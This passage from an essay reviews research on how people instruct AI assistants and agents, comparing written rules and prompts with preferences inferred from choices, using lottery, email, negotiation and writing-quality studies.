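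Their comparison supports the economic argument only in part. Some terms are missing from contracts because they weren't worth drafting, others because nobody foresaw the situation. Maya's rule is hard to classify. She would have agreed at once that condolences were different, but she probably never considered whether saying so was worth the effort, since she typed two words and closed the page. It is also too easy to say afterwards that missing words weren't worth writing. Raising the stakes would test the economic explanation, since people who left something out to save time should include it when they have more to lose.

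### Whether better models have eased the work

More capable models should help more with poor wording than with missing information, and more with common expectations than with personal ones. They can cope with clumsy phrasing and make better guesses about what most people want, so a current assistant might well write Priya a proper letter despite Maya's rule. But it can't guess that Tom hates exclamation marks unless it has seen evidence of this or asks.

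People have started to delegate larger jobs, with more decisions and fewer chances to correct them along the way. Suppose an agent works for three hours and there is a 10% chance that an unstated requirement makes its work useless. The expected loss is 18 minutes of work, so spending three minutes to state the requirement may be worthwhile even for a single job. One participant in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* compared the experience to steering a rover on Mars, where a wrong command takes effect long before anyone can reverse it.

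In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) described where software developers in Bangladesh spent their effort when "vibe coding", which means telling an AI agent what a program should do and letting it write the code. The researchers surveyed 116 people who used AI coding assistants, then watched 14 developers build a small application with their own tools and interviewed them.

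The developers wrote less code, but they did more planning and checking. They put plans in files for the agent to follow, stopped it between stages for approval, and wrote down their team's conventions in documents that the agent loaded automatically. When the interviewers asked what people would do differently with more time, those who answered mentioned planning, better prompts and more testing, and none mentioned writing more code themselves.

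The survey respondents were also still unsure which instructions worked. Of these respondents, 60% usually or almost always planned a prompt before writing it, and 83% often broke complex tasks into smaller prompts. Yet 89% said they at least occasionally changed the wording without knowing what helped. The participants in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* had much the same problem with GPT-3, although few were as methodical.

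Some of the developers' choices fit the break-even calculation. One developer fixed small faults by hand because he could finish "in the time I spend giving it instructions". Shared instructions could be worth the effort because a whole team used them on every task. Two developers whose teams had such documents could quickly navigate code they had barely typed, because the agent had followed conventions they already knew. Instructions written by strangers were less useful. One survey respondent who tried some got the wrong folder layout and inconsistent names.

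Latif and colleagues conclude that using these tools well is a separate skill from programming. One developer with 14 years of experience said he didn't have much "AI literacy". This fits the third explanation, but the evidence comes mostly from people's own accounts, and the researchers didn't measure whether better instructions produced better software.

These studies also didn't compare older models with newer ones. To find out whether writing instructions now takes less skill and effort, researchers would need to have people write instructions for the same task and test them on models from different years. Small requests have probably become easier, and people have probably used the improvement to attempt bigger ones. Petridis and colleagues expect the need for step-by-step instructions to fade as models get better at inferring what people mean, but they think people will always have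 to communicate their goals.

### What training should change

If the third explanation accounts for most of the difficulty, training, practice or a better writer should close most of the gap between the outputs people get from their rules and the outputs they would accept. Training should help people who don't know what to tell a model, and practice should help those who misjudge how it will respond, as long as they can see the results of each change. People who have the skill but don't think the rule is worth the time need a better reason to write it.

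In an early study with discouraging results, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) had 16 people use two GPT-4 assistants to get help with PowerPoint and Excel. One assistant consulted the software's documentation and responded to every prompt with tips for improving it and a rewritten version people could use. Its answers were more accurate and relevant, but people didn't notice, and they used and rated the two assistants about the same. Most had trouble seeing how their prompts affected the answers.

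However, tips on a screen are a much weaker treatment than proper training. The participants also knew too little about the software to recognise a better answer, so they could hardly learn from comparing answers. Maya can tell a good email from a bad one, so she should find it easier to learn what her instructions do.

Having a better writer write the rule would test this explanation more directly, because the result wouldn't depend on Maya's writing skill. The writer could be a person or an AI, like the one that wrote the prompts Ellis and Huang have studied. If Maya explains what she wants and a good writer turns this into a rule that suits both Tom and Priya, her problem was mostly with writing. If the writer succeeds only after showing her drafts or asking her questions, as some writing tools do, the drafts or questions may be part of the reason. If she tells good writers everything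 she can and their rules still fail to predict which emails she will accept, skill and effort were not the main obstacle.

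## Whether people's choices say more than their instructions

Instead of writing rules, Maya could let her assistant infer what she likes by recording which drafts she sends unchanged and which she rewrites. Economists distinguish a *stated preference*, what a person says they want, from a *revealed preference*, what their choices show they want. Either could be the better guide. A one-sentence rule can cover every email Maya will ever send, whereas a few choices are compatible with many different rules, but the sentence helps only if she can write a good one.

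### Thirteen gambles and a prompt

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) directly compared people's choices with their instructions. In their example, a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington might end up with a non-refundable ticket and an extremely long layover. Their experiment used gambles, which are much simpler than flights.

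American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each lottery was a list of cash prizes and their chances, shown with five summary figures such as its average payment. The participants then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them in similar problems. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices as they wrote. They had some reason to write a good prompt, because their bonus could depend on a choice an agent made by following it. Later they made their own choices in 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these to score an AI's predictions.

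Ellis and Huang excluded people who had pasted text into the prompt or written nothing informative, which left 267. For each person, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the 13 new choices from the earlier choices alone, and separately from the prompt alone. The researchers also tried some other sources of information:

| Basis for the prediction | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Claude, knowing nothing about the person | 65% |
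| Claude, with the person's own prompt | 71% |
| Claude, with a prompt that Claude wrote from the person's choices | 73% |
| Claude, with the person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

The three-point gap between choices and people's own prompts is statistically reliable but small, about two extra correct predictions for every five people. Claude got 65% right with no information. The prompts added about six points to that, and the choices added about nine.

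Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the accuracy of a prompt. Two choices from the easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better or paid far more on average, raised accuracy only to 68%, presumably because nearly everyone answers those questions the same way. When predicting answers to the easy questions, Claude did slightly worse with prompts (95%) than with choices (99%). It may have applied some people's rules too literally, as Maya's assistant did.

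The economic model describes a person mainly by how much they dislike risk. Its score was not statistically significantly better than Claude's, so Claude was probably making good use of the 13 choices. But no question in the second set exactly repeated one in the first, so we can't tell how often people would have contradicted themselves, or how close 74% is to the best possible score.

### Better words from the same choices

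To test whether better-written prompts would do as well as people's choices, Ellis and Huang gave Claude each person's 13 choices and the same instructions for writing a prompt. Claude's prompts scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the score for the choices themselves. They averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own prompts, and used words such as "expected" and "value" where people favoured "highest" and "chance".

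In this task, then, words could convey nearly everything Claude could learn from 13 choices. This counts against the strong claim about tacit knowledge, that nobody could write a rule capturing what a person judges by. But lotteries suit written rules unusually well, because everything that matters about them is a number and the screen already showed the useful ones with labels. Maya has no such number for how stiff her drafts are on average.

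People could see their own choices as they wrote, so forgetting doesn't explain why they did worse than Claude. They may have thought a better prompt wasn't worth the time. The researchers based each bonus on one choice from one of four sets, and at most two of those sets depended on the prompt. Three extra points of accuracy would have changed the lottery behind someone's bonus less than 2% of the time. The gap was smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, which fits an explanation based on skill and effort.

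A repetition with a different model, GPT-5.4, complicates this. The prompts GPT wrote from people's choices scored only 71%, no better than the prompts people wrote themselves. GPT scored 74% when it read Claude's prompts, so it could evidently follow a good prompt but didn't write one. Typing takes a model no effort, so GPT's weaker prompts suggest that describing 13 choices well takes skill as well as effort. The evidence for how much a written prompt can convey here therefore depends on Claude's prompts alone.

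Ellis and Huang offer a second piece of evidence that people's writing was the problem. When a person's prompt was closer in meaning to Claude's version, the accuracy gap between their prompt and their choices tended to be smaller. But similarity explained only about 1% of the variation in that gap, and the result was not statistically significant.

People who write instructions can differ a great deal even when they all want the same thing. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for AI agents that bargained over a used Toyota, both as buyer and as seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy from a dealer for $22,000, so each pair of agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more when their agents got a larger share. They saw examples of good and bad instructions and could run as many trial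 negotiations as they liked before submitting their own.

The researchers supplied the goal in this experiment, so nobody had a personal taste to express. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, and they depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' personal characteristics accounted for about 17% of the variation, and a numerical representation of the text they wrote accounted for 63%. Using more capable models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". But writing good instructions for selling a car also takes some knowledge of bargaining, so some of these writers might have done just as badly briefing a human negotiator.

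### Who gains from showing, and who can tell

In the lottery experiment, Claude's predictions were more accurate from choices for 46% of people, more accurate from prompts for 28%, and equally accurate for the rest. Using choices instead of prompts helped most for people whose choices most often broke a standard theory of how to choose between gambles.

In *expected utility* theory, a person multiplies the value they place on each prize by its probability, then picks the gamble with the higher total. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If $u$ is the value they place on a prize, then $u(30) > 0.8\,u(40)$. Dividing both sides by four gives $0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$, so they should also prefer a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $40. Many people instead choose the 20% chance of $40, a kind of pattern that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Ellis and Huang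 used these probabilities in some of their questions, but the prizes here are only for illustration.

Each person had four opportunities to show such a pattern or its reverse. A quarter of people never did, and 23% did three or four times. For those who never did, prompts predicted their judgments about as accurately as choices did. Each additional pattern lowered accuracy by 4.1 points with the prompt and 2.6 points with the choices, so for someone who showed all four, predictions from choices were about seven points more accurate.

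Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. A person who follows expected utility only has to explain how they value money, while others also have to explain how they treat different probabilities. This seems plausible, but a short rule can sometimes describe these preferences too. "Take a certain prize, but if nothing is certain, go for the bigger one" fits the pattern above quite well. Such a rule might still have failed in the second set of questions, because the researchers replaced the certain prizes with 95% chances. An agent would then have had no instruction that exactly applied, even if the person felt much the same about a 95% chance as about certainty.

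Before making the second set of choices, people decided which agent should act for them in another set that could determine their bonus. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations. On average, the agent based on their choices did better than the one based on their prompts. People who picked the prompt-based agent tended to expect the opposite, while those who picked the choice-based agent were right on average but greatly overestimated its advantage.

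People would have done slightly better overall by always trusting the choices, which would have been right for about 62% of them. But even someone with excellent self-knowledge couldn't have picked the better agent every time, because with 13 questions, one lucky prediction could decide which agent scored higher.

### Whether people are wrong about urgent emails

Prompts helped Claude in the lottery experiment, but less than choices did. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) goes further and claims that designers who rely on what people say they prefer will be misled.

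The researchers wanted to know when an email program should offer to draft a reply. Fifty people who regularly handled email at work imagined they were project managers at a technology company. They compared pairs of requests and picked the one they would rather have AI help with. GPT-5 had written 16 requests, one for each combination of four features: whether the request was urgent, whether it took a lot of work to answer, whether the sender was important, and whether it was routine or new. In one, a director needs new percentages on a slide for a call in an hour. In another, the chief legal officer wants a comprehensive plan by the end of next month.

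Each person compared 15 pairs, giving a reason each time, for a total of 750 comparisons. They then ranked the four features by importance. The researchers compared people's stated priorities with priorities inferred from their choices, as in older research on policy capturing. The effort a reply required correlated 0.60 with how strongly people as a group wanted help, while urgency's correlation was about zero. Yet people ranked urgency first, which Lai and colleagues call "a complete preference inversion".

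The rankings don't support that description. Effort came a very close second to urgency, with an average rank of 2.18 against 2.06, where 1 is most important. A true inversion would have put effort last. People could also answer the survey question, which was about how important each feature was "in terms of an email worth drafting", without thinking about AI help.

The evidence that urgency didn't matter is weak too. It rests on only 16 requests, so a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about -0.5 to 0.5. A group average can also hide opposite preferences. Suppose half the people want more help when they are in a hurry, and the other half want less because they won't have time to check the draft. Urgency would then matter to all of them, but its average effect would be zero. People who ranked it first would have been right, since they were ranking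 how much each feature mattered, regardless of direction.

Lai and colleagues also tested how well different weights predicted the 750 comparisons. Weights meant to reflect the stated rankings (40% urgency, 30% effort, 20% sender and 10% whether the request was routine) predicted 57.7% correctly. Weights based on behaviour (no urgency, 55% effort and 22.5% each for the other two) predicted 61.3%. Equal weights predicted 58.9%, and always guessing the more common answer would have predicted 55.2%.

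The researchers derived the behavioural weights from the same comparisons they then used them to predict, which favoured those weights. The comparison also understated how well people's stated priorities could do, because weights of 40% and 30% turned a near tie into a clear lead for urgency. Even so, the behavioural and stated weights differed by only 27 comparisons out of 750, and the stated weights did worse than equal weights by just nine. Every rule also applied the same weights to everyone, so the comparison can't show whether Maya's own ranking would help predict her choices.

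People's reasons at the time of choosing seem to fit their behaviour better than their rankings did. They mentioned urgency in 20.3% of these reasons, but they also mentioned that a reply was complex in 14.7% and that it was too simple to need AI in another 12.8%. In the survey afterwards, 66% of people mentioned urgency and 32% mentioned effort. Lai and colleagues take the jump from 20.3% to 66% as a sign that people were reconstructing their reasons, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected, but the first figure is a share of reasons and the second a share of people. Someone who mentioned urgency in three of their 15 reasons could accurately mention it again in a summary.

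A much larger set of ratings also suggests that comments on particular answers are more useful than general priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses data from 1,396 people who stated how much seven qualities of AI answers mattered to them, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. Their stated priorities were related to how they perceived the answers, but revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Their written feedback revealed more. For example, length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for shorter answers, even in a previous conversation. Their general priorities didn't predict this difference.

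If emails are similar, Maya's comment that one draft is "too stiff" may predict her later reactions better than a form on which she ranks professionalism against warmth. But in these data, information about the individual improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, whereas a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11.

### When people teach each other in words

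People can be very good at passing on rules in words to another person. *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019) describes an experiment in which one person learned to recognise an invented species by clicking on 50 drawings to see which ones belonged. The rule might be "bugs without wings" or "flowers with purple petals or thorns". This person then explained the species to a partner in an online chat, and each of them separately sorted 50 new drawings.

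The students had never seen a labelled example, but on average they were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than their teachers. They also spent 57 seconds less on each species, though some of the teachers' extra time went on clicking. Teachers relied heavily on general statements such as "they have saber teeth". Students also picked up their own teacher's misunderstandings. On average, they disagreed with their teacher on 11.1 of the 50 drawings, compared with 13.5 when Chopra and colleagues paired them with someone else who had taught the same species.

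These teachers had several advantages over a person writing a prompt. They had just worked out a short rule from examples, and they could usually describe its parts in everyday words. Their students could also ask questions, and more of the messages about the species came from this back-and-forth than from the teacher's unprompted explanations. Teaching went badly when a teacher didn't find the obvious word, as when one described wingless bugs as "like a worm".

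In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested how much teaching depends on having the right words. Pairs of people played a game in which a learner steered a figure around the screen to collect shapes. Some shapes earned a point and others lost one, but only the teacher could see which. After each round, some teachers sent written messages, and others played the round themselves while the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners said which of eight kinds of object were valuable.

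Writing and demonstration both worked for a simple rule, such as blue objects being good and pink ones bad. Writing worked better for complicated rules, such as one that rewarded filled pink shapes and hollow blue ones. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule that was too simple.

In a second experiment, Sumers and colleagues hid the objects' colours and shapes from some teachers, who could see only where the valuable ones were. These teachers could still write things like "first 3 positive", but their learners did much worse with anything beyond a simple rule. Hiding the features barely affected demonstrations, because most teachers demonstrated by collecting as many points as they could.

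Maya is often in the position of the teachers who couldn't see the features. She can tell which drafts are good but can't name what makes them good, so she might do better to show her assistant some examples. When she does have the words, as in "never use exclamation marks with Tom", telling it is quicker and more exact. *Show or Tell?* (2020), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, similarly describes demonstration as robust but nonspecific. It also reports that teachers who could name the features often pointed out the most valuable objects at once but mentioned the worthless ones much later or never, so even a teacher who has the words can leave out part of the rule.

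Showing also moves some of the mental effort from the teacher to the learner. For a moderately complicated rule, teachers who demonstrated found the task easy, but their learners found it hard. Teachers and learners both found written teaching easy when the teacher could see the features and hard when the teacher couldn't. Maya may not care about the learner's effort if the learner is an AI system, but the system can still infer the wrong rule. If the three stiff drafts she rejects are also the three longest, her assistant may learn to write shorter drafts instead of less stiff ones.

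People also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. In a grid game in *Showing versus Doing*, people asked to show the task visited a wider variety of tiles and retraced their steps much more often than people who simply did it. Participants in the lottery experiment knew that an agent would learn from their first 13 choices. They could only pick one of two lotteries each time, so they had little room to demonstrate anything extra, but they may have chosen more carefully than usual. The drafts Maya sends while rushing to catch a train might be a poorer guide to her preferences.

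### Which preference should count

These comparisons of choices and prompts treat a person's later choices as the right answer. If someone wrote a prompt telling the agent to take the higher average payment but later chose the safer lottery, the agent lost a point for following the prompt. This is reasonable for predicting what people will do, but less so for doing what they want, because people act out of habit or make mistakes. Maya might tell her assistant to hold any email she writes after eight in the evening until morning, then override it three nights in a row. Her choices suggest that she likes sending late emails, but she may have written the rule because she doesn't want to be someone who likes sending them.

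Her rule could also reflect what she wants less accurately than her choices do, because people may state an ideal or whatever sounds respectable. Lai and colleagues suggest, for example, that wanting help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people to settle such conflicts themselves, again using lotteries. They first explained six basic principles of choice. One was that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Another, called independence, rules out the Allais pattern described above. About 85% of people wanted their choices made according to these principles. Only about 10% wanted the same for deliberately absurd versions, such as preferring C to A in the first example, so people weren't agreeing to everything.

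The same people then broke the principles in their own choices, about as often as people who hadn't endorsed them. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflicts, people changed their choices to fit the principle in 47% of cases, gave up the principle in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in just over a third. People therefore later judged many of their original choices to be mistakes, and an agent that learned from those choices would have learned the mistakes too.

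Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. They worried that the absurd principles had made the sensible ones look more attractive, and that only people who had endorsed a principle could revise. So they left out the absurd principles and let everyone reconsider everything. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

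They also displayed the lotteries so that people could see what each would pay in the same circumstances, which gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, both lotteries offered a 20% chance of €30, but the first offered a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is better judged by these odds alone. But the display showed that, in one outcome with a 20% chance, the first lottery would pay nothing and the second €30. Someone who would hate to miss out in that way could sensibly choose the second. Herweg and colleagues found that intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for the other three principles they studied, but not for the one in this problem.

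This disagreement affects how to read Ellis and Huang's finding that choices had the largest advantage among people who showed the most Allais patterns. If those patterns are mostly mistakes, the prompts may have described what people wanted better than the scores suggest. If they are mostly intentional, people had real preferences that their prompts failed to convey. A follow-up could show people the questions on which the two agents disagreed and ask which answer they would want an agent to give. For Claude, the agents disagreed on a quarter of all the questions. Exactly one agent had to be right each time, so a three-point gap means that out of every 25 disagreements, the agent based on choices was right in about 14 and the agent based on prompts in about 11.

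Even asking people what they want may not give a lasting answer. Kanwal and Tran argue that preferences have several layers and change as people interact with AI systems, which increasingly influence what people come to value and endorse. If Maya's assistant keeps offering her breezy drafts and she keeps accepting them, her record of choices will partly reflect what the assistant offered.

When a person's choices conflict with their instructions, an agent could ask them about it before acting, much as models already ask questions in a method called GATE. If it doesn't ask, which of the two it follows may depend on the model. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the choices and the prompt. On questions where the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang attribute this to differences in how Anthropic and OpenAI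 train their models, though they did not test that explanation.

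## How much of a preference can be written down at all

In the lottery experiment, the prompts that Claude wrote from people's choices predicted new choices about as well as the choices themselves. But a lottery is a short list of numbers, while the qualities that make a story gripping or an email stiff have no ready-made descriptions. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how much of people's preferences can be put into words across many kinds of writing. They gathered 2.8 million texts from seven fields (software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour), along with people's existing verdicts on them. A verdict might be a conference accepting a paper, an editor putting an article on a homepage or Reddit users voting for a joke. They turned these into 42 tasks, each of which was to predict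 a verdict from the text.

### Programs, criteria and a trained model

The researchers compared three predictors. The most limited one uses only programs, which can, for example, count paragraphs or check whether a software patch passes its tests. The second adds written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. A language model marks each text against every criterion, and a statistical model learns from past verdicts how much weight to give each mark. The third, the *full model*, is a language model trained directly on the texts and verdicts, so it can learn to recognise qualities that nobody has named. One version also takes the criteria marks as input, and the researchers use whichever version does better.

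The *articulability gap* is the part of a shared preference that the full model predicts but the written criteria do not. The researchers measure it using AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose we pick one popular story and one unpopular story at random. AUC is the chance that a predictor gives the popular one a higher score, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of the preference that the criteria capture is then

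$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\text{AUC of criteria} - 0.5}{\text{AUC of full model} - 0.5}$$

One task was to predict upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts. The criteria had an AUC of 0.665 and the full model 0.792, where chance is 0.5. The articulated share is the criteria's gain over chance divided by the full model's, which is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%. Programs alone had an AUC of 0.609, so their share is 37%.

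The 57% is how far the criteria got from guessing to the full model's performance. Nobody asked readers for their reasons, so the figure doesn't show what share of those reasons they could explain. The full model ranks about one pair in five the wrong way round.

### Criteria the search missed

The share depends on how good the criteria are, so the researchers searched extensively for good ones. They showed a language model texts with their verdicts, asked it to propose criteria that predicted the verdicts, then showed it the cases those criteria got wrong and asked for more. They also drew on a collection of 53,413 criteria from online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. For the stories, AUC rose from 0.607 with 8 criteria to 0.665 with 144, and seemed to be levelling off at about 0.668.

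A search can level off because it has found everything or because it keeps looking in the same places. To estimate what was missing, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to work out how many species they haven't yet seen. If most of the animals in today's traps belong to new species, many more species probably remain unseen. Let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round that were new, and $G$ the AUC that the search has added so far. If the search tends to find the most valuable criteria first, those still missing should add at most about $G\mu/(1-\mu)$. For the stories, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so the missing criteria should add at most about 0.009 to the AUC.

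That estimate was much too low. When the researchers added criteria found by three other published methods, AUC for the stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, more than four times the predicted gain. The gain exceeded the prediction in ten of the thirteen tasks where they could check. The ecologists' method estimates what more of the same search would find, so it doesn't account for other criteria that a different search can find.

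With the extra criteria and the allowance for missing ones, AUC for the stories reached 0.712 and the articulated share rose from 57% to 73%. Averaged over the thirteen tasks, the unarticulated share fell from 38% to 21%. Criteria that other methods found, or that the researchers expected further searching to find, therefore accounted for almost half of what had looked impossible to put into words. Some gap remained in twelve of the thirteen tasks, though in one it was only 0.001.

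Other improvements made less difference. The researchers estimated that better judges would have raised the AUC of the criteria by at most 0.031, and better wording by at most 0.05. Combining the marks more flexibly didn't help. Using separate criteria for different kinds of story didn't help either, though it might have if, say, horror and romance readers wanted opposite things.

### Things the full model shouldn't count

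The full model could also have an unfair advantage, because it can learn from anything that correlates with a good verdict, even if it has nothing to do with quality. For example, software contributions sometimes contained notices that a bot had added when someone accepted the contribution. Transcripts of comedy sketches included their transcribers' signatures, which could hint at whether a sketch had aired.

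To find such features, Spangher and colleagues scrambled the words of a text and checked whether a measure still predicted the verdict. A measure of quality should no longer predict it once the words are scrambled. They also compared texts of the same length or genre, and asked a language model whether each suspicious feature was related to the quality of the work. To correct for a feature, they deleted the text responsible for it, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its influence statistically.

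For the stories, they listed 70 suspicious features, including very short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. Subtracting all of them lowered the full model's AUC from 0.792 to 0.737. The articulated share for the same stories therefore depends heavily on which corrections we accept:

| Comparison | Criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main search only | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
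| With other methods' criteria and an allowance for missing ones | 0.712 | 0.792 | 73% |
| Same criteria, suspicious features subtracted from the full model | 0.712 | 0.737 | 89% |

The comparison in the last row is biased in favor of the criteria. Short paragraphs may help make a story tense, so subtracting their effect removes some real quality along with the noise. The adjustment also subtracts the features from only one side of the comparison. With it, the full model stayed ahead of the main search's criteria in only three of thirteen tasks, and the researchers consider the other ten results uninformative for these reasons.

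The researchers put more weight on a different check, in which they gave one predictor both the criteria and the suspicious features, then added the full model's score to see if it still improved predictions. For the stories, it raised AUC by 0.099. So there is good evidence that the full model learned something about stories that these criteria didn't express, but the unexpressed share could plausibly be anywhere from about a tenth to two-fifths.

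### Jokes, prizes and crowds

Across fields, the criteria captured most of what the full model could predict. Spangher and colleagues found that the criteria captured at least 85% of it in software, mathematics, journalism and law, though they missed up to 28% on single software tasks and up to 26% on single mathematics tasks. The criteria missed the most in fiction and academic peer review, at 34–39%.

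These percentages can be unstable when the full model is not much better than guessing. For accepted answers on a mathematics forum, the full model's AUC was 0.644. The criteria had an AUC of 0.632 in the main results but 0.574 in a later comparison with other methods. This modest difference lowers the articulated share from 92% to 51%.

On the forum r/Jokes, written criteria captured about 85% of the predictable part of the voting. This surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the strongest criteria were whether a joke misdirects the reader before a reveal and whether people are likely to share it.

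The criterion "people are likely to share it" is easy to write down, but applying it takes a good sense of what people find funny. Polanyi would have called it a maxim. The researchers count it as articulated because a language model can use it to give a useful mark, and they accept that this makes articulability depend on the judge. With the same criteria for jokes, their best judge had an AUC of 0.752 and the weakest they tried had 0.679. Part of that difference may be because they developed the criteria using the best judge, but some of the knowledge evidently comes from the judge rather than the criteria. In the extreme case, a perfect judge could apply the single criterion "is it funny?", and humour would count as entirely articulable.

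The gaps also tended to be smallest when experts picked a few winners and largest when crowds voted. In academia, the articulated share was 64% for prizes, 61% for conference acceptance and 58% for citations. Gaps also tended to grow with the number of people who took part in each decision, with a correlation of 0.46 over 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues relate this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which a community holds and keeps changing. They also suggest, more simply, that editors and juries may favour qualities they can name because they have to defend their selections.

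The contrast looks sharpest in fiction, where one annual best-of list had no gap and Reddit votes had a 43% gap. The list may have had no gap only because the full model had too few examples to learn the editors' taste. The model had only 1,568 stories and did badly, with an AUC of 0.593 compared with 0.605 for the criteria. The researchers found no general link between how predictable a task was and how large its gap was, but that doesn't rule out too little data as the explanation here.

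### What the criteria leave out

To understand the gap, two people read 50 texts per task that scored much higher under the full model than under the criteria, and described what the texts had in common. They could often spot and name qualities such as clear writing, twists and novelty but had trouble describing them further, much like the chatbot users who knew a reply was wrong but couldn't say how to fix it.

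Novelty may be missing for a different reason. The full model has trained on thousands of stories from the same forum, while the judge marks one story at a time. If the twist is that the narrator was dead all along, the judge can't tell from the story whether regular readers have already seen that twist twice that week. Better wording wouldn't help much, because the judge lacks experience of the other stories.

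These omissions matter when people use criteria to choose between texts. In sixteen tasks, people had already picked a favourite from each group of texts, such as several answers to one question. The full model's top choice matched theirs more often in thirteen of those tasks. For the Reddit stories, its match rate was 6 percentage points higher.

The researchers then had language models write 18 candidate stories or answers for each human prompt in a set, and added the human responses. On average, the full model's top-ranked text was at about the 70th percentile when ranked by the criteria, but the criteria's top-ranked text was at only about the 60th percentile when ranked by the full model. Stories scored higher on the criteria if they had escalation, payoffs and dialogue, whereas the full model gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Spangher and colleagues conclude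 that selecting by written criteria loses more of the unstated preference than selecting by the full model loses of the stated one. They compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

I would expect some of that asymmetry whatever people liked, because the full model can use most of what the criteria measure, as well as things it has learned that the criteria don't capture.

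No people judged the generated texts either, so the experiment compares two models' preferences. Nobody trained a model on the criteria to see whether its writing got worse.

### A crowd's taste and Maya's

The study is less informative about a single person writing rules. Spangher and colleagues divide a preference into what programs can check, what written criteria add, what only the full model predicts, and a remainder that contains both random noise and personal taste. If Maya hates exclamation marks and most people don't mind them, her dislike belongs to the remainder. It could still be very easy to write down, so a large gap between written rules and a crowd's preferences doesn't imply a large gap for her.

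The criteria also came from language models or the existing collection, and no expert wrote a rubric for the study. An experienced fiction editor might have found criteria that the search missed, and the success of the other search methods makes this more plausible.

The full model may miss some of what people share, which would make the articulated share too high. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, the criteria had an AUC of 0.668 and the full model 0.777, so the articulated share was 61%. But the average recommendation of half of a paper's reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881. Measured against that figure, the criteria's share falls to 44%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since reviewers' recommendations help determine the decision, but it shows that the full model's AUC is not an upper limit.

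Spangher and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap, such as weak judges and badly worded criteria, and what remains is consistent with tacit knowledge. But they don't claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself, and the record of Reddit votes would be the same whether or not the voters could have explained them.

### Compressing choices into principles

A full rubric can have hundreds of criteria, more than Maya would want to read. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) asked how much of a set of choices a short list of principles could capture. They reversed Constitutional AI, which starts with written principles, by starting with the choices and looking for at most $n$ principles that let a model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

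Their method first shows a language model one comparison at a time, including which answer the person preferred, and asks for principles that would explain the choice. Many of these are near-duplicates, so the method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group at random. A model then applies each remaining principle to every comparison and records whether the principle favours one answer, favours the other or isn't relevant. The method drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few. Finally, a model uses the finished list to predict people's choices.

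Suppose Maya compared two drafts of each of 30 emails, 29 to close colleagues and one a condolence letter. The rule "Select the more informal email" might match her choice for all 29 emails to colleagues and fail only on the condolence letter, which would put it near the top of the list. The method counts that failure as a single mistake, however much it matters to her.

To test the method, Findeis and colleagues derived principles from 65 comparisons of AI answers and tried them on 65 others. GPT-4o did about as well with the principles as without them. This was hard to interpret because the model's choices already matched most people's, which left little for a list to add. So the researchers reversed every choice, as if people had preferred the answers they rejected. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices without principles, but with 66% when given principles derived from the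 reversed data, so the list clearly conveyed some information about the preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, did no better than guessing with the same lists, another sign that what a rule conveys depends on its reader.

The researchers also derived three principles for each of two users, using 9 choices from one and 12 from the other. Each list helped predict its own user's choices but not the other user's. This is the closest of their experiments to Maya's situation, but they had too few choices to hold any back, so they tested each list on the same choices they had derived it from.

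### Different lists, same score

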